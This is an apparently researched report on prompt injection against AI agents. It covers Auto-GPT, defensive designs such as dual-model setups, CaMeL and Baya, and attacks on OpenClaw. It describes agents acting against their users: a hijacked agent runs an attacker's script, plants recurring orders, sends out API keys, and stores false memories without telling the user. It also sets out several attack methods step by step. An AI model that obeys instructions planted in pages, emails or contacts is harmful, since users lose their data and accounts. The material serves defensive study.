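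An attack on a home user might never have appeared in these records. The evidence, such as a visited page, a short script and an altered file, would have been on the user's own computer. A user whose OpenAI key had been stolen might have noticed only an unexpected bill. But an attacker would have had to wait for one of a limited number of agents to find the page, and easier targets were available. The lack of reports makes widespread attacks unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against isolated ones.

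GCVE's record for the settings-file flaw includes an estimate, dated 9 June 2026, of a 0.053% chance that someone would try to exploit it in the next 30 days. The estimate comes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that uses information about a flaw and past attacks. About 17% of the flaws that EPSS scores had lower estimates.

EPSS does not estimate whether anyone exploited the flaw in the past, or whether an attack on a particular user would succeed. By June 2026, probably few people were still running a version of Auto-GPT from before July 2023, and OpenAI had already shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4. So the estimate would probably have been low even if attackers had used the flaw three years earlier.

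OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-1881* gives an estimate of 1.4% for the shell filter bypass, about 26 times the estimate for the Docker escape. Part of the difference may be that the databases describe the filter bypass as a network attack that needs no user interaction, and the Docker escape as an attack that requires local access. Like the severity scores, neither description accounts for the prompt injection that has to succeed first.

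## The dual-model proposal and later designs

The June 2023 fixes limited what hostile code could reach, but the model that chose Auto-GPT's commands still read text from untrusted web pages. Two months before Positive Security published its attack, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) had proposed keeping such text away from that model. Researchers have since built several agents on this idea. These agents resist injected commands far better than Auto-GPT did, but cannot attempt some of the tasks people gave it.

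### Two models and a controller

Willison's assistant combines two language models with an ordinary program. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as an email or a web page, and has no tools. Willison assumed that attackers might take over the quarantined model at any moment, so the design must stay safe if they do.

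The ordinary program, which Willison called the controller, passes work between the two models. When a tool or the quarantined model returns text, the controller stores it under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then ask for a summary of `$VAR1`, or have it shown to the user, without reading the text.

Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice". The controller can then check that the answer is in the set and pass it on. An attacker might cause a wrong answer but could not use it to carry new instructions.

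Suppose a user wants a web page summarised and the summary saved to a file. In Auto-GPT, the page's text reaches the model that chooses the commands:

| Step in Auto-GPT | Untrusted data | Can they affect the choice of command? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reads the request and chooses `browse_website` | None | No |
| Auto-GPT loads the page and has a model summarise it | The page | Not yet, but they can alter the summary |
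| Auto-GPT adds the summary and five links to the context | The summary and links | Yes, from this point on |
| GPT-4 chooses the next command, normally `write_to_file` | The summary and links | Yes, GPT-4 may choose `execute_python_code` |
| GPT-4 chooses `task_complete` | The summary and links | Yes, GPT-4 may choose to continue |

In the dual design, the same task would go like this:

| Step in the dual design | Untrusted data | Can they affect the choice of command? |
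|---|---|---|
| The privileged model reads the request and asks for the page | None | No |
| The controller loads the page and stores it as `$PAGE` | The page | No, the privileged model receives only the name |
| The quarantined model summarises `$PAGE`, and the controller stores the result as `$SUMMARY` | The page and summary | No, but they can alter the summary |
| The privileged model chooses `write_to_file` and a file name, and the controller fills in `$SUMMARY` | The summary | No, but it determines the file's contents |
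| The privileged model ends the task | None in its context | No |

A hostile page can make the summary false in either design, but in the dual design Positive Security's script would at worst have ended up as text in a file. If the assistant later read that file as its own notes, the page's text would reach the privileged model, so the controller would have to track where the file came from.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and he worried that a mistake in a later feature would let untrusted text reach the privileged model. For example, an error message that quoted the page might let that text through.

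The user also sees the quarantined model's output. Willison imagined an injection that made the model encode the user's private data as a block of meaningless-looking characters, with a message offering a funny picture of a monkey to anyone who pasted the block into a certain website. The design also treats everything the user enters as trusted, including text copied from a hostile page.

### Which tasks allow a fixed plan

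Positive Security had ruled out the dual-model design for Auto-GPT because the agent needed to use each result to choose its next action. One of the firm's example goals was to develop and run a social news website. An agent with that goal would have to read documentation, write code, find out what failed and decide what to try next, so nobody could list its commands in advance.

A result can influence the next action without supplying any instructions. Suppose a user asks for a comparison of five popular headphones. The pages to open aren't known until the search has run, but a program written beforehand can run the search, open the first five results and have each one summarised. The search results supply the addresses for commands already written in the program. The program can also contain conditions, such as skipping any product that costs more than $200.

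An agent built on the dual-model design cannot follow an online installation guide, because the privileged model would have to read the guide to get the commands, and the design forbids that.

In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) estimated how many web tasks depend on instructions that the agent finds while working. They reviewed 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that includes copies of a shop, a forum and a code-sharing site. For each task, they asked whether someone could write the complete program from the user's request and a description of the website's functions.

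They judged that 699 tasks (81%) needed only ordinary code. The other 161 needed a language model to interpret some text, for example to decide whether a review was negative, but the program could still set the steps in advance. No task required new instructions from the web. Their example of a task that would was reading the user's emails and completing every action item in them.

These figures show that Positive Security's objection does not apply to web agents in general, but they are weaker evidence about Auto-GPT. Piet and colleagues classified the tasks by hand and did not run an agent on them. They also assumed that every website offered a complete and trustworthy set of functions for programs to call, but the real interface of the benchmark's forum supports only 33% of its tasks. WebArena consists of fairly well-defined errands, whereas some people wanted Auto-GPT to write and debug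 software.

### CaMeL and the source of each value

An attacker who cannot change the steps of a plan may still change the data those steps use. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example of this weakness in the dual-model design. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan, but a hostile line in the notes gets the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model never sees the address, so it has the document sent to the attacker.

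The paper's remedy is a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model when some text needs reading.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. An address extracted from an email is as untrusted as the email.
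4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy.

A policy might let the assistant email known contacts but require the user's approval before emailing an address that came from an untrusted document. In the example with Bob, the user would then have a chance to notice the wrong address.

CaMeL guarantees that fetched text cannot add a step to the program and that no tool call breaks the policy. The second guarantee depends on the quality of the policy. The DeepMind team acknowledged that prompt injection was "not fully solved", because someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of approval requests. A policy also does little to stop an agent from saving a false summary when the user has asked it to save a summary.

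The team wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools for tasks such as banking and travel. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later extended AgentDojo to groups of cooperating agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. The researchers had switched off the security policies, so the improvement came from the fixed programs alone.

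They also built an attack that worked even though every agent used CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applications on Slack. Another agent fetched the applications from a database that contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but its program pasted the summary into a request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

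The 0.2% is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack on the handoff between agents would work. Auto-GPT could start other agents and send them messages, so even with CaMeL it would have needed protection at that handoff. Peters-Gill and colleagues added a separate channel for untrusted data between agents, which reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. Their version completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

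CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that it took significantly longer than defences that only filter text or add warnings to the prompt.

### Plans for a screen the planner cannot see

Dual-model designs reduce task completion much more for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write a complete program before the agent took its first screenshot. While the program ran, a quarantined model found buttons and answered questions about the screen.

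The planner had to plan for pop-ups, failed clicks and windows that might already be open. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of each plan was alternatives that a given run never used.

Foerster and colleagues report that their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, the agent completed 62 of 109 tasks by that measure, but only 31 (28%) on a single attempt. The 109 tasks were apparently those that Claude had completed without the protection.

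An attacker can also exploit the branches in a plan. A plan for browsing the web will probably include a step to dismiss cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement that looked like one. The quarantined model mistook it for a real notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because the attacker adds nothing to the plan and only chooses among the paths in it. Checking the screenshot against the page's code stopped only some versions of the attack, and using a second model to check the quarantined model's answers was also unreliable.

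*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that asks the user for clarification before settling on a plan when only an untrusted observation could establish one of the plan's conditions. This removes some of the attacker's choices but gives the user more questions to answer.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Researchers from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other organisations proposed a more general rule. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to arrange this:

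| Pattern | How it limits untrusted text | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never receives their results | Nothing through fetched text |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change what a call contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misjudged |
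| Dual model | The planner handles results only by name | Falsify the results |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The agent drops the user's prompt before writing its reply | Influence the steps before the prompt was dropped |

The support for these patterns is argument rather than measurement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten possible applications and described how each design would reduce usefulness, but gave no rates for attacks or completed tasks.

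One of the applications is an assistant that organises files. If its plan contains only commands to find and move files, an injection cannot make it run anything else, but might still get it to find confidential files and move them to a shared drive. A fixed plan therefore protects less when its commands are powerful. If Auto-GPT had followed a fixed plan that included `execute_python_code`, an attacker who could influence the script would have needed no other command.

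Their coding agent is even more like Auto-GPT. In the safest version, a quarantined model reads outside documentation and converts it into a formal list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most. An injection is unlikely to survive that conversion, but the conversion also removes the explanations and examples that programmers usually rely on.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model. This supports Positive Security's view of Auto-GPT. They advise building agents for specific applications instead.

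### Baya, a web agent that writes its program first

Later in 2026, a group that included several of the researchers behind the WebArena analysis put its argument into practice. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built a web agent called Baya. They first prepared a set of functions for each website by hand, such as searching for a product or posting a comment. For each task, Baya then works as follows:

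1. A coding model receives the user's request and descriptions of the functions. It has no access to the live website.
2. It writes a Python program and tests it on made-up responses.
3. A separate process runs the program on the real site.
4. If the program fails, the coding model receives a restricted error message and may revise the program, up to three times.

Text from the website can supply values to the program and determine which of its branches runs, but it cannot add an operation. In 98% of runs, no language model read any of the site's content while the program was running.

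Chow and colleagues tested Baya on 84 attacks from WASP, which counts diverting an agent separately from completing an attack. None of the attacks diverted Baya, whichever of three models wrote the programs. They diverted an ordinary ReAct agent 25.5% of the time when it used a browser, and 16.2% of the time when it could also use Baya's functions. Well-defined functions were evidently not enough to protect an agent that kept choosing actions after reading the page.

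The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they count diversions. Almost none of the attacks on the ordinary agents achieved the attacker's goal either. The highest rate was 5.6%, for one model on one site, so the test could show little improvement in completed attacks. Baya's security rests mainly on its design, and the test usefully checks that the researchers built it correctly.

Baya also completed more ordinary tasks than the agents it was compared with:

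| Agent | Tasks completed | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |
| ReAct with functions and a browser | 66.7% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
| ReAct with a browser only | 55.1% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |

This result is surprising for a restricted agent. Chow and colleagues suggest that models are good at writing programs and that an ordinary agent has more chances to go wrong because it must choose between functions and mouse clicks at every step. Task selection may also have helped. They removed 42 tasks as ambiguous or impossible, and a design that settles everything in advance would probably have suffered most from the ambiguous ones. They also left out 31 tasks involving more than one website.

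Baya did worse on some of the ordinary tasks in the security tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the forum, it completed 61% of them, compared with 92% for the ReAct agent that had the same functions. The attacks diverted neither agent, so in that case the restrictions reduced task completion without a measured benefit.

Several attacks remain possible. A dishonest seller might still get Baya to put the wrong product in the basket, because Chow and colleagues did not try to prevent attackers from influencing the outcome of a permitted task. Error messages are another possible route for an attack, since they go back to the model that writes the program. Baya's rules forbid these messages from containing anything from the website, but a single badly written function could break that rule.

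Preparing the functions automatically would make Baya practical on more websites but add another risk. Piet and colleagues point out that hostile text on a site could influence a model writing functions for that site. The attack would then affect every later program that used those functions.

Positive Security's objection still applies to Baya when a task's instructions come from what the agent reads. Chow and colleagues say Baya cannot find an email from the user's boss and do whatever the email says. They suggest that when an agent discovers it needs new steps, it should stop, explain the problem and let the user make a new request. An installation guide could still help, but the user would have to decide which of its steps to adopt.

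### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Developers can also keep the agent's design and train the model to ignore instructions in fetched text. This would suit Auto-GPT better, because each result could still influence the next action. But if the user wanted the agent to follow an installation guide, the model would have to follow the guide's steps and reject any that an attacker had added, which might look very similar.

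Such training can make a model less useful. *PromptArmor* (2025), a study of a filter, left trained defences such as SecAlign out of its comparison because they did poorly on AgentDojo even without an attack. It attributes this largely to their weaker ability to follow instructions. The leading companies seem to have avoided such a large loss, since their models resist most known injections and remain good at ordinary tasks.

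Known injections are a weak test, however. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the kind of trial and error that Positive Security had done by hand. A language model wrote an injection, received only its success rate, and used that to write a better one. After a few rounds, many defences that had looked strong against AgentDojo's fixed attacks did much worse. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Some defences that restricted the agent's actions held up much better.

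PIGuard is a separate filter, so its result does not measure how well training works. Chow and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* and *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, and conclude that models taught to separate instructions from data remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Ma and colleagues report that the strongest attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences. Those attackers had the model's weights, a great deal of computing power and full knowledge of the defence. Someone attacking a commercial agent would normally have much less, so 90% is closer to a worst case than to the rate to expect in practice.

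Even fixed attacks divert some recent models. In Baya's tests, they diverted the ReAct agent with functions and a browser in 53% of cases on the forum when it used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but never when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A user who relies on training therefore depends heavily on the particular model and may have to reconsider after every update.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the agent to do whatever the text called for than when the user specified the action. Plan-first designs such as Baya cannot handle such open-ended requests without going back to the user. Developers who want an agent to handle them without that step have to rely on training and filters.

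## OpenClaw, a second popular open-source agent

Agents that take open-ended requests have become far more capable since 2023, and OpenClaw is one of the most popular. This open-source program runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. A user who is away from home can ask it to summarise the day's email, add an appointment or run a program on that computer. Within three months of its release, security researchers had used a web page to make it run their code.

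### From Warelay to version 2.0

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. He renamed it CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot in early January. Anthropic, whose model is called Claude, then made a trademark complaint. Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw three days later.

By 2 March, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub, compared with the 161,310 that Auto-GPT had after a year. Small businesses and freelancers used it to find sales prospects, as some of BabyAGI's users had done. Tencent and other Chinese companies announced services based on it. In March, the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks because of security concerns.

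Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August. According to the project's blog post "OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally", it grew out of a push for simpler setup and a better browser interface. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) also lists changes to memory, plugins and security. Later releases include OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), which added full backups.

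### Defaults compared with Auto-GPT's

The table compares Auto-GPT in June 2023 with OpenClaw in spring 2026. The OpenClaw column relies mainly on the project's security documentation as it stood in May, before version 2.0.

| | Auto-GPT | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text it reads | Web pages and search results, plus email with a plugin | Web pages, search results, email, chat messages, shared contacts and attachments |
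| Accounts it can use | OpenAI and any service the user added a key for | Any the user connects, typically email, calendar and messaging |
| Files it can reach | Its working folder, and more on some installations | Nearly anything the user can open |
| Isolation | A container for Python scripts | A sandbox that the user has to switch on |
| Approval | Before each command | None for commands on the host |
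| Working hours | Until the task ends | All day, with regular checks of its own |
| Model | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo | The user's choice, such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

OpenClaw's shell command, unlike Auto-GPT's, is on by default, and many of OpenClaw's other tools are specific uses of it. The sandbox is off by default, so an attacker who hijacks a default installation has no container to escape from. The OpenClaw project describes running commands on the host without approval as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Users can require approval, restrict which commands can run, or turn on the sandbox.

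OpenClaw is stricter than Auto-GPT in some respects. It ignores chat messages from a stranger until the user approves the sender. It also puts markers around web pages to label them as untrusted. The models people use with it are much better than GPT-4 at recognising an injection, but also better at carrying out an attacker's instructions when an injection succeeds.

### A web page that left standing orders

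McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, describe an attack very similar to Positive Security's. The researchers, from the security company HiddenLayer, prepared a web page with hostile instructions. The user asked OpenClaw for a summary of the page, and the attack went as follows:

1. The page told the model to download and run a script. It also imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses for the model's private reasoning, which made the instruction look like the model's own thinking.
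2. The model ran the command on the host. OpenClaw did not ask the user first.
3. The script added instructions to a file of recurring tasks.
4. OpenClaw had the model go through this file every 30 minutes. Each time, the model checked the researchers' server for new orders and carried them out.

By the second step, the researchers' script already had the user's permissions, so they could have done anything the user could. They added the last two steps to show that an attacker could stay in control. One of their later orders made OpenClaw send them the user's API keys and messaging tokens, which OpenClaw stored unencrypted in a single file.

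The attack on Auto-GPT required the user to approve the commands in advance and restart the program before the attacker's code reached the host, whereas the attack on OpenClaw required neither. Both attacks changed a file that the agent would load later, but OpenClaw loaded its task file automatically, 48 times a day. It also copied the file into the system prompt of each new session, where trusted instructions normally go.

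Making this file read-only would be inconvenient, because the agent could no longer record tasks that users ask for, such as a weather report every morning. McCauley and colleagues suggested that users approve any change to the files that make up the system prompt.

They also tested the markers around untrusted pages. OpenClaw removed exact copies of these markers from a page, so an attacker could not use one to fake the end of the untrusted text. But it left near-copies in place, and the model treated those as real markers. The researchers published no success rates for any of these attacks, so their work shows that default installations were vulnerable but not how often an attack would have succeeded.

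McCauley and colleagues did not report a response from the maintainers. Under the project's general policy, the maintainers usually close a report of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a sandbox, an access rule or another documented boundary. A default installation had no sandbox or approval step for the page to get past, so they would probably have closed a report of this attack. The injection against Auto-GPT likewise never received a CVE number.

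### An instruction in a contact's name

The maintainers did change the program after a second set of tests. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes attacks through items people share in messaging apps. In one, the attacker sends the victim a contact with a very long name, which starts normally but then has blank space followed by an instruction to install a program. The app shows only the start of the name, so the victim sees nothing odd and might forward the contact to OpenClaw and ask it to look up the person's business.

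OpenClaw converted the contact into a line of text inside the user's message, with punctuation marking where the name began and ended. The attacker's text included the same punctuation, so the name appeared to end early and the rest looked like something the user had typed. SQL injection works similarly. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, downloaded and ran Imperva's script, which created an empty file to prove the attack had worked. The same method also worked with a contact file and with the label on a shared location.

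Imperva had first hidden the instruction in an image, and the model did not follow it. The company thought developers had trained models against hidden text in images but not against hostile contact names. That may be right, but the contact's name also reached the model as ordinary text in the user's message, which would have given it more authority than words in a picture. Imperva did not test these explanations separately or report how many attempts it made.

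In version 2026.4.23, the maintainers moved contact names and location labels out of the user's message and into a separate field for untrusted information. This gives the model a better indication of where the text came from. But the model still reads the field and could follow instructions in it, so the change doesn't provide the guarantee of a parameterised query. Imperva found that other personal assistants converted contacts in a similar way.

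### What changes when an agent is always on

Attacking an Auto-GPT user meant publishing a page and waiting for an agent to find it, but an attacker who knows that someone uses OpenClaw to read email can simply email that person. OpenClaw's approval of new chat contacts does not prevent this, because the hostile text arrives in a mailbox the agent is supposed to read.

The user may also be away when the agent reads an injected instruction. OpenClaw runs a regular check, which its developers call the heartbeat, without waiting for a message from the user, and may report back only if it finds something important. An Auto-GPT user who watched the screen had a chance to notice a strange command. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes OpenClaw as a "long-lived process" that uses the permissions it received during setup, so access the user granted for one task can remain available to an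 attacker weeks later.

Connecting an agent to private accounts can also let an attacker steal data without running any code. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, read untrusted text and communicate with the outside world. Greshake and colleagues' assistant had all three abilities but used a simulated mailbox, while OpenClaw users connect their real ones. OpenClaw can also send messages in the user's name, so people who have never installed it may receive an attacker's text from someone they trust.

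The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Varonis ran four phishing simulations, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on an OpenClaw agent connected to a Gmail account full of invented business correspondence. In one, the agent responded to a plain email by forwarding mock passwords for a cloud service and a fake customer list to an outside address.

Varonis called this "agent phishing" and distinguished it from prompt injection because the email contained a believable request and no hidden instructions. The distinction matters when building a filter, since there may be nothing suspicious to detect. The result for the user is much the same, because a stranger can control the agent through text in both cases. The Hacker News notes that a patch cannot fix this and that users have to limit what the agent can do on its own.

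An attack can also take effect later. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tried to plant false memories in OpenClaw and similar agents with a single email. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the memory, did not tell the user and acted on the memory in a later session. A false memory might change how the agent handles a payment or answers a health question.

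Simple handwritten injections never got GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to store the false memory. The researchers then trained another model to write the emails, using a local imitation of the agent for practice. These emails usually succeeded against both models when the agent was checking mail in the background. When the user asked the agent to list everything it had done, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 usually revealed the attack, but it often stored the false memory anyway. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so a spam filter might have stopped some of these attacks.

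### Malicious add-ons and exposed servers

News coverage of OpenClaw often groups these attacks with two other problems. One is malicious "skills", which are instructions and code that users can install to teach the agent a new task. In early 2026, attackers published skills that told OpenClaw to download a program that steals passwords from Macs. Users choose to install these skills, as with any malicious app, and the remedy is to vet skills.

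MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, lists compromised skills separately from instructions that arrive through web results and messages. The two categories can overlap, since a skill can also contain an injection.

The other problem is that some people accidentally exposed their agent's control server to the internet. McCauley and colleagues counted more than 17,000 such servers in February. About a third ran versions with a known flaw that let an attacker take over the agent if its user visited a malicious page. An attacker who reaches the controls this way can give the agent orders directly, without misleading the model. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that such mistakes with permissions were a classic security concern.

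### What had changed by version 2.0

The project's documentation describes prompt injection as "not solved". OpenClaw advises users to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage in advance. It treats system prompts as only "soft guidance" and relies on sandboxes, approvals and restrictions on tools for real enforcement. This advice is considerably clearer than Auto-GPT's 2023 release notes.

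Some of the documentation's advice is weaker than it sounds. It recommends that a separate agent without tools read untrusted material and pass a summary to the main agent. Unlike in Willison's dual-model design, the model that chooses the commands then reads the summary. Positive Security got its instructions into Auto-GPT through such a summary.

OpenClaw's developers closed several attack routes before version 2.0. PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Flaws Let Prompt Injections Hijack Agent Configs (CVE-2026-35650)* describes a flaw that let a hijacked model rewrite the agent's sandbox rules and plugin permissions. Auto-GPT's writable settings file was a similar flaw. The developers fixed OpenClaw's in version 2026.4.20, and by May the agent could change only a short list of its settings. New settings were protected unless a developer added them to the list. This is safer than protecting dangerous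 files one by one, as Auto-GPT's developers did, because any setting the developers forget stays locked.

In September, the project reported on an audit that the security firm Trail of Bits conducted as part of an OpenAI initiative. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws, none critical, which the developers fixed in version 2.0 or in a parallel long-term version. Some of the flaws arose because the program checked one thing and then acted on another, the same kind of error that let commands past AutoGPT's shell filter.

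Version 2.0 made OpenClaw easier to install but did not change its most important default, which left the sandbox off until users turned it on. The simpler installer probably also attracts people who are less likely to know they should turn it on.

### The case for accepting the risk

OpenClaw's defenders argue that its freedom makes it useful. "The only rule is that it has no rules," Ben Seri of Zafran Security told Fortune, adding that this was part of the game. An assistant that cannot read email or run programs is of little use to someone who wants it to do those things. The installer also warns users that the system is insecure.

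OpenClaw's founder, Steinberger, gave a more detailed defence in a blog post about the project's security. He wrote that the project had received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026 and had closed 746 of them as invalid. It had rejected 95 of the 109 that claimed a critical flaw. Many of these complained only that the agent could run commands, which it was built to do. He also said that ordinary users had lost features because of fixes for threats most of them would never face.

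These figures are good evidence that many reports were poor, but they provide little information about prompt injection. The project's policy does not count most injections as vulnerabilities, so the project could have closed reports of effective attacks.

Steinberger also criticised *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objected that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". His objection about the guardrails is fair, but McCauley and colleagues found in the same month that a default installation had shell access and no sandbox. Steinberger also replied that OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent, and that people who share an agent also share its powers. This addresses attacks by people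 allowed to talk to the agent, but not attacks through an email or web page that the agent's only user asked it to read.

Some evidence supports the argument that better models resist injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every handwritten injection in Zhang and colleagues' tests, while the older Sonnet 4.5 accepted some. In its documentation, the project advises users to choose the strongest recent model for any agent with tools and warns against small or old ones. But the specially trained attack succeeded against the newer models too. A better model therefore protects users well against careless attackers, but much less well against attackers who can practise beforehand.

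The user's consent also has limits. McCauley and colleagues found that the settings page could show the tool for fetching web pages as disabled when it was on, so even a careful user might not have known which risks they were taking. The contents of a mailbox also belong partly to the people who wrote to its owner, and a customer whose details are in a forwarded list never agreed to let an agent handle them.

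### How common injected text is on the web

Researchers wrote the attacks described so far to use in their own tests. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions that other people had already put on public web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as requests to ignore previous instructions. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

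They confirmed 12,075 injections among 1.2 billion addresses. The injections were on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000, from only 285 sites. Two other sources, which scan the internet for servers, brought the total to about 15,400. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates.

Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% came from commenters. Many operators seemed to want to keep AI programs away or reveal them as bots. Across all the sources, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 to identify bots, for example by making them give a telltale answer. Another 1,500 were meant to influence what a model would say about a person, product or organisation.

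The most common template was a request for random numbers. None of the ten most common contained instructions to run a program or send out private data. Nearly half of the injections in Common Crawl were in the headers that a server sends with a page, so some of the text may never reach a model.

The researchers ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages with such injections. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, which is how Auto-GPT extracted its pages. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. If an agent opened pages at random and followed 8% of the injections it encountered, it would follow one about once every 1.5 million pages.

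This is a low risk for ordinary browsing, but the count probably misses the most dangerous pages. The search relied on familiar phrases, which a successful attack may not use. Positive Security found that plain instructions worked against Auto-GPT, and Imperva's text resembled an ordinary request to install software. The study also covered only public pages, not email or private messages, where an attacker can send text directly to a chosen OpenClaw user.
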